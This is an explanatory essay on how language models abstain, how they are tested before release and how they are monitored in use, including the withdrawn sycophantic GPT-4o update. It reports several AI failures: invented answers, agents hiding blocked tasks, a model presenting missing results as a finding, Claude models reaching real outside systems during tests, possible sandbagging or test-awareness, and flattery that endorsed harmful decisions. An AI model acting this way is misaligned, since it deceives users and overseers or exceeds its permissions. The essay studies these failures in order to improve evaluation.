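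Invented answers are avoidable despite this result. A program that answered only from a database of known facts and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. Post-training could move a model towards this behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score, however unlikely it is to be right.

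"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests, covering subjects from science questions to repairing software, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a made-up claim. The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would do little while developers compete on all the others.

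The weak point in the argument is the step from tests to training. Scoring rules show what would raise a developer's ranking, but not how much the developer cares about it. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, is an awkward example. The researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to the technology site Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, the highest accuracy any model had reached. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining.

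### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each test question that states a confidence threshold $t$ and the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9.

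This is Chow's rule in another form. Set the cost of a refusal at $c_r = 1$ and the cost of an error at $c_e = 1/(1-t)$, and subtract the cost of each outcome from 1. A right answer then scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and an error scores

$$1 - \frac{1}{1-t} = -\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Chow's threshold, $1 - c_r/c_e$, comes out as $t$. At 0.95, the threshold for the invented bank's cheques, the penalty would be 19 points.

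A hypothetical comparison of two models shows how much the scoring matters. Both can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 80 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
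| Always guesses | 680 | 320 | 680 | 360 | −280 | −2,200 |

The guesser wins only under ordinary marking. GPT-5.5's results are similar. Out of 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and about 38 incorrectly, and abstained on about 5. It would score about 19 at a threshold of 0.5, but about −57 at 0.75, which is worse than abstaining on every question. It might have abstained more if the instructions had stated the larger penalty.

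School exams have long penalised wrong answers. The American SAT used to deduct marks for them, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that well-known tests should adopt it instead of leaving it to new ones. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to different penalties. If it were hidden, a cautious model could do best under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers would keep arguing about which penalty was fair.

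### Do models respond to the penalty?

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested this on university-level mathematics questions with ten options. They removed the correct option and told each model that it could abstain, should do so if no option was valid, and would lose a point for a wrong choice. The table shows how often models chose the right answer when it was listed and how often they abstained when it was missing.

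| Model | Right when the answer was listed | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% |

So Claude Sonnet 5 picked a wrong option about one time in five, and a lack of knowledge does not explain most of these errors. Even on questions it had answered correctly in every repeated run, it chose a wrong option 19.4% of the time when the right one was removed. All these models have successors, which may do better.

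Kim and Jung also varied the penalty between half a point and two points for six of the models, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. This is only limited evidence that the models ignore penalties. A right answer was worth 4 points, so the break-even confidence rose only from 11% to 33%, and a well-calibrated model would probably have few answers in that range. But Kim and Jung cite another test, RiskEval, in which models often failed to abstain even when the penalty was high enough to make abstaining the better choice.

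The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When Kim and Jung stated the penalty but did not mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had reliably solved. Mentioning that possibility reduced the rate to 9%.

A deeper problem with training on penalised scores is that, like Chow's rule, it depends on accurate confidence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a penalty gives a model an incentive to abstain without ensuring that it can estimate its chances of being right accurately. Training could in principle correct overconfidence, since answers that keep losing points should become rarer, but the model would have to learn which of its confident answers are wrong.

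Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some other limits. Their scoring treats all errors as equally bad and does not account for partly hedged answers or useful questions back to the user. Giving the assistant a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails. The tests also differ from ordinary use, where hardly anyone who asks a chat assistant a question states a confidence threshold.

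### Questions that nobody could answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is faulty. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the right reply is to ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 questions that call for such a reply, from 20 sets of data, and mixed them with ordinary questions. They cover six situations:

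- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer has changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's meaning is unclear.

For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence of ordinary test questions, so a word problem might become "How many apples are left?"

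A reply counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the flaw in the question or answered only the answerable part. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched people's 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary tests.

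Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. They compared two of these with the ordinary models that other researchers had built them from. The extra training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. When Kirichenko's team let one of the reasoning models write more working, its accuracy rose further while its abstention stayed the same or fell. The working often included doubts that the final answer left out.

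A third comparison supports Kalai's argument more directly than a list of scoring rules can. The researchers tested copies of one open model, Tülu 3, saved at successive stages of post-training. Training it to imitate good replies and to learn from people's preferences mostly improved abstention, although not for questions with missing background. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention.

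However, the 24% figure comes from two open research models, and every model tested dates from early 2025 or before. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model. The 24% figure is a good reason to test each new reasoning model, but it does not show that today's models have the same fault.

Invented names test how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, as the coffee stain did for the digit reader. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names of bacteria, asked how much was known about each species, and allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of names for which a model claimed some knowledge ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5, but GPT-5 did better than GPT-5-nano in Kim and Jung's mathematics test. A good abstention score on one kind of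 question is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will abstain on another.

### One faulty problem about a payphone

Some reasoning models detect that a question can't be answered and answer it anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a problem that asks for the price of a 36-minute call and gives a rate of 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but no price for the first sixteen. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would typically note in its working that the first price was missing, then assume one and calculate a total. It invented an answer to more than two in five of the problems where its working identified a missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to express this in their answers.

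Li and Gu used this to train the model without any new facts. They made a frozen copy and told it to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain otherwise. They then adjusted the original, which had no such instruction, until its token probabilities on the payphone problem were closer to the copy's. Ten adjustments on this one problem were enough to change its replies in history and graduate-level science as well:

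| Qwen3-4B | Handled unanswerable questions correctly | Answered ordinary questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| After training on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The improvement is impressive, but more than half the questions in this test were unanswerable. On these figures, if fewer than about 8% of real questions were unanswerable, the trained model would give fewer correct replies than the original. Under Chow's rule, the trained model could still be the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

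### Training the model or filtering its answers

Engineers in the 1990s put the reject option outside the network, whereas recent methods often train the language model itself to abstain. TruthRL, for example, rewards a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. This is the same as Kalai's scoring at a threshold of 0.5.

Comparing the two approaches is hard because a model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its safest 5%. The researchers therefore compared methods at the same share of questions answered.

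When answering the same share of questions, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was because TruthRL gave better answers or because it was better at choosing which answers to withhold. They measured the second by the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. This share was 84% for TruthRL, 59% for a simple filter based on token probabilities, and 85% for a filter based on semantic entropy. The semantic entropy filter was therefore as good as TruthRL at deciding when to abstain, and TruthRL's advantage over it came from having learned to answer more of this kind of question correctly.

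Zhang and colleagues next trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that used the models' internal activity. The filtered models had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two methods may be about equally accurate. The filter is more practical because a company can adjust its threshold at any time. TruthRL's share of answered questions barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, so a hospital and a quiz site would get a similarly cautious model.

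Terven and colleagues also had more success with a filter than with training the model itself to abstain, which brought no consistent gain. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original's answers to trivia questions, and compared it with a filter based on the original's own judgement of its answers. Per 1,000 questions, the self-judgement filter let through 202 answers, of which about 46 were wrong. The trained filter let through 309, of which about 45 were wrong, so users got roughly 110 more correct answers.

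Both filters were set up on one collection of questions, TriviaQA. On a second collection, NQ-Open, the trained filter still scored higher than the simpler one, but it lost so many points through errors that abstaining every time would have scored better. A threshold chosen for one cheque design can likewise fail when the bank changes the design, but chat assistants face this problem far more often because their users keep changing the subject.

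A filter also needs somewhere to send the questions it stops. Yang and colleagues trained small models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger model. This resembles the cheque reader's reject queue, with the stronger model in place of the clerk. With the best method, reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B made the right choice on about 88% of mathematics problems and kept its ability to solve them.

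Another version of the same model, trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, attempted 82.4% of the problems. It could solve 81.8%, so its refusal rate looked almost ideal. But only 79% of its choices about whether to attempt or refuse a problem were right, and it would have done better by attempting them all. Counting refusals, the easy form of monitoring that Chow suggested, would not have revealed this.

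### Refusing a harmful request

A chat assistant also refuses some requests because the answer would be dangerous. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, a wrong answer is less harmful than a right one, so refusing matters more as models become more capable. Chow's rule does not cover this case, since it assumes that a correct answer does no harm.

Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing to prevent harm can look alike in a reply such as "I can't help with that", but they need different tests and different fallbacks. A model that doesn't know the answer should point the user to a better source, but it should not do this for someone who wants to poison a person. Kirichenko and colleagues separate abstention from refusals for safety, policy or copyright reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, has separate chapters on safe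 replies and hallucinations. Li and Gu found some evidence of the same division inside a network, since their payphone training changed how often the model abstained but left its refusals of harmful requests intact. A company that combines both kinds in a single refusal rate cannot tell whether a rise means more ignorance or more caution about harm.

### Agents that do not report a blocked task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. If a manager asks an agent to summarise five contracts and one file is missing, the agent should summarise the other four and say that it could not open the fifth. If it doesn't mention the missing file, the manager has no reason to doubt the summary. The harm is similar to that of an invented answer, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

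OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports more omissions of this kind in the company's newest models. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI treats this as a form of dishonesty. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a section called "Blocker Deception", and the card for GPT-6 Astra places a test with a broken search tool under deceptive interactions with users.

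The company added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. Like GPT-5 with the unreadable documents, the model can evidently report the problem but does so more reliably when told to. Businesses that build their own agents on GPT-6.2 would presumably need to write and test similar instructions.

An agent can also stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Telephone services similarly asked callers to confirm a city, but those callers were still on the line, whereas an agent's manager may have gone home and left it to work overnight.

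When AT&T's automated operator failed, its program sent the switch a request for a person, so it did not have to describe the failure in words. An agent's developers could handle simple obstacles in a similar way. The software that runs the tools already receives an error when a file is missing, so it could attach a list of failed steps to every finished task, whether or not the model mentions them. This list would catch the missing contract, but not a contract that the agent opened and misunderstood.

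## Testing a general model before release: from approving each use to testing for dangers

A business could test an agent on the company's own files to find out how it handles a missing contract. In 2020, OpenAI began selling outside developers access to GPT-3, a general language model. Their programs sent the model text over the internet and received a continuation. OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate every consequence of a product meant for almost any task in English, so it reviewed each application itself before the developer could release it.

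### What developers had to show

The review applied even to small trials. Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, counting the developer's own colleagues. A developer who skipped the review could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently.

OpenAI published the main questions its reviewers asked: whether OpenAI already supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the users would be. Developers also had to confirm on the review form that they had read the company's guidelines.

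OpenAI considered open-ended programs, which let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially easy to misuse. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the program, or limiting the length and subject of the text. Such limits made a general model more like a narrow system. For example, Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* describes an application that answered questions only from a file its developer had written. OpenAI's guidelines classed such applications as "almost-always approvable", though reviewers still decided each case individually.

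OpenAI refused uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and applications that did too little to prevent misuse by their own users. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that in February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit programs that wrote tweets or Instagram posts. A single post is harmless, but such a program could produce thousands.

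OpenAI's published questions did not cover how often the application was right. A company that wanted to summarise insurance claims had to explain who would read the summaries, but OpenAI did not list an error rate on sample claims among its requirements. The FDA had asked PAPNET's maker for a statement of intended use and then required a trial to support it. OpenAI's review resembled the first of these steps and was mainly meant to prevent misuse.

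### How the review ended

Nine months after the launch, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*. A small team could review that many, since it averages about eight new apps a week. But tens of thousands of developers were already building on the model. If 20,000 of them had each submitted one app a year, the reviewers would have had about 80 to decide on every working day.

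OpenAI relaxed the process in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reports that the company credited new safety features, including a free content filter, for the change, and that it could still review applications before launch. OpenAI expected to keep simplifying the process as its safeguards improved.

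On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, provided they submitted their application and followed the rules. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. The only reason given in the change log is a move to an "outcomes-based approach", but the number of applications probably mattered too.

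Three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone type anything. In 2020, OpenAI's reviewers had treated that kind of application as the riskiest.

By then OpenAI had begun to measure the model separately from its uses. It had developed measures of toxic language and classifiers that detected content its policy prohibited, such as hate speech, and it used both to improve its training data. It acknowledged that individual outputs were difficult to classify reliably, and that their effect on society was even harder to measure at the scale of its service.

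### What a release test covers in 2026

Developers now publish most of their pre-release tests in a system card, their own account of how they tested a model and what they found. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, measure general ability. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A bank that wants an agent to update customer records can learn from these results that the newer model is better and faster, but not how often the agent would change the wrong customer's record.

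Testers also try to provoke harm, a practice called red-teaming. They ask for dangerous instructions, disguising the requests in many ways, and count how often the model complies. If 1,000 attempts of one kind all fail, the true success rate for that kind is probably below 0.3%. But at a rate just under 0.3%, a million attempts by the public could still succeed nearly 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the public's attempts resemble the testers', whereas real attackers look for methods nobody has tested and share the ones that work. The designers of the postal test deck didn't have this problem, because they could assume that nobody was addressing envelopes to fool the machine.

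A third group of tests looks for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Here a low score is the reassuring result, which makes these tests harder to interpret than acceptance tests. A cheque reader that scores badly on a fair sample is bad at its job, but a model that fails to design a weapon may be unable to do so, may have been given poor instructions by the testers, or may have held back.

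Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can from the model. In cybersecurity tests, for example, they normally remove the safeguards that ship with the product, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. This makes sense for estimating the worst case, but it departs from the FDA's old advice to test the final production model. For a hospital, the safeguards are part of the product. A filter that blocks questions about poisons might also block a doctor's question about an overdose, and a test without the filter can't show how often that happens.

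The same document describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during such tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Testing a cheque reader carried no such risk to outsiders.

Testers must also consider whether a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, along with the possibility that its models have hidden abilities. Neither concern arose with an address reader, which processed test envelopes the same way as real mail.

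### The risk report as a safety case

The *Risk Report* looks much like a safety case, with numbered claims that each have their own supporting claims. Kurd and Kelly had complained that nobody had produced a convincing safety case for a neural network. One part of the report argues that the danger from misalignment (unintended aims in a model) is low. It claims, for instance, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.

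The report covers a few kinds of catastrophe across all uses of a system, rather than one particular use. Much of the argument about misalignment concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models. One supporting claim is that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely by comparison. That may well be right, since an agent inside Anthropic, unlike an agent at a bank, could interfere with the training of later models. But the bank's ordinary problems, such as a payment to the wrong account, are far too small to appear in an argument about catastrophe.

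A developer would find it hard to add a claim about every customer's work. It can sample from an enormous number of real conversations, but most have no agreed right answer, and only the customer knows how serious a mistake would be.

### Epoch's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, much as a bank would test a cheque reader on its own cheques. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would get, and attempted each task once, without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

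Epoch's staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work.

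For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The report might have looked fine to a reader who did not check the experiment's setup.

Both leading models had successors within weeks, so Epoch repeated the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score roughly the same on the index Epoch compiles from general benchmarks. An employer who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point gap. If the second round had about as many tasks as the first, the gap equals the full score on about two tasks, so chance may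 explain part of it.

The test result also depends on the standard used. Two Claude models' analyses of a data centre were as good as a contractor's, so an employer who was satisfied with the contractor could have accepted the models. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report before a person sees it is a weak safeguard.

Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would be far too low for a cheque reader, but it is enough for charts because a bad one is easy to spot and redo.

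### Whether one employer's results apply to another

Another work test reversed the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 suppliers of specialist data, in fields such as finance, law and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. Their ranking should be less subject to chance than Epoch's because they used more tasks, but it averages over eleven fields, and a bank needs to know about only one or two.

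The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's finished work. Human judges compare the agent's results with a professional's on freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and newer models may do better.

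That figure is closer to the banks' read rate than Epoch's percentages are, because it counts whole jobs. But neither headline score separates the work a model flagged as doubtful from the work it delivered with confidence. A cheque reader that read only 15.8% of cheques could still save a little typing if it rejected nearly all the others. If an agent instead delivers every project and gets 15.8% right, the client has to check them all.

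Even a high score on such tests would not show that a model could do a job. Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A clerk who processes loan applications, for example, also has to notice when a document is missing and find out who has it.

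Hospitals can learn less from existing benchmarks than banks can. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 33 of 48 business and financial occupations as covered by the 29 benchmarks in its index, but only 12 of 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. Across the whole economy, the benchmarks touch 924 of 18,797 listed tasks, or about 5%. The difference between the two sectors is large, though Mercor has an interest in finding gaps because it supplies data for training and testing models, and its index omits some benchmarks.

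### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside scrutiny has grown much faster for catastrophic risks than for ordinary uses. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic sent METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used them. In an outside review, METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a no. METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

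In October 2026 METR reached a similar verdict on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

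A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues were reviewing the position in July, and by November Anthropic was selling newer models.

They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six METR evaluators have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

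OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed subject. Outsiders need OpenAI's consent to probe its safeguards because its usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".

### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, it can still require redactions but has no veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

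Anthropic soon used that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. METR's opinion was better informed because of its deeper access, but the public had to take more of it on trust.

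METR still used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for AI models than it did for PAPNET, because a finding published three months late may concern a model the company has already replaced.

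Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the embedded evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) had rejected the comparison a month before the announcement, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses such ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees. METR later published reviews with conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which answers part of the criticism but not the point about authority. METR can only publish its opinion and cannot keep a product off the market, as the FDA could with PAPNET.

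### What a hospital or bank would still have to test

A hospital could reasonably conclude from METR's reviews that the models Anthropic had in July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it would not learn how often those models invent a diagnosis. A system card that reports a low rate of invented answers is more relevant and might help the hospital choose which models to try, but the developer picked the questions used to measure that rate.

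OpenAI's policies now make customers responsible for the rest. They prohibit using its models to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include medicine, insurance and credit, or to give tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. These rules require a fallback, as the 2020 reviewers often did, but nobody at OpenAI has to approve it before launch. The customer must also decide what counts as a high-stakes decision. Refusing a loan clearly does, but reading the amount on a cheque may not. In 2020 the bank could have asked OpenAI's reviewers, whose approval it would have needed anyway.

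The customer also has to repeat its test for each new model. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November. A hospital that began a two-month trial like the one at Davis when GPT-6 Astra came out would have finished at about the time the new version arrived. The hospital could then test again, or keep using the version it had tested for as long as the supplier offered it.

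Retesting takes much less work for a bank than for the hospital. Once people have established the correct amounts on 5,000 cheques, a program can run each new model on the same images and count the errors overnight. At the hospital, each new model writes new notes, and doctors would have to read all of them.

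## Watching a general assistant in use: the withdrawn GPT-4o update and today's monitors

A business that rents a model can often keep using a tested version for a while. Most ChatGPT users cannot, because OpenAI changes the model for everyone. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

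OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this first account "relatively thin". Three days after the first account, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

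### How the training changed

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used several reward signals to score GPT-4o's replies. These signals measured whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave). The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data.

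Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. Raising approval's share by 15 points still leaves the frank reply ahead, by 0.70 to 0.64. Two such changes would each pass if tested alone, but together they raise the share to 50%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

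### The tests the update passed

OpenAI first ran the updated model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and habits with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

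The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025), the Model Spec had a whole section against it. The specification of the sleep monitor Questar had likewise lacked targets to test against.

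OpenAI's own experts also tested the model by talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against good test results and satisfied users. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

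The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI judged the model partly by its thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used as a reward in training. A larger trial would not have solved this, because more ratings only give a more accurate measure of what users like.

VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Some of these replies may have raised the score, since a person who wants to stop taking a necessary medicine may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the decision.

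### Five days from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI's second account gives most of the dates, and The Decoder (2025) adds the order in which users got the old version back:

| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | OpenAI watched early use and decided that the model was not behaving as it should |
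| Late on Sunday 27 | OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the old version back by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

OpenAI noticed the problem from early use and "internal signals", including user feedback, but does not say which convinced it. The public complaints probably helped. People who complained were presumably judging the model's character over several conversations, while a thumbs-up rates a single reply.

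The change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, and the full return to the old version took about 24 hours. This fallback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier model and knew how it behaved with the public, including its faults.

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so tens of millions of people probably used the update before OpenAI withdrew it. A bank can correct a misread cheque afterwards, but OpenAI had no way to correct bad advice the update had already given.

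OpenAI released the update over two days, while NYNEX had allowed a summer to introduce its recorded questions. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of users for the first week, only about 5 million people would have received it. But the company had already tested the update on a small group and misread the result, so a slower release would have helped only if someone had looked at more than the ratings.

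Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would give more weight to its experts' impressions. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, because it had not announced this one.

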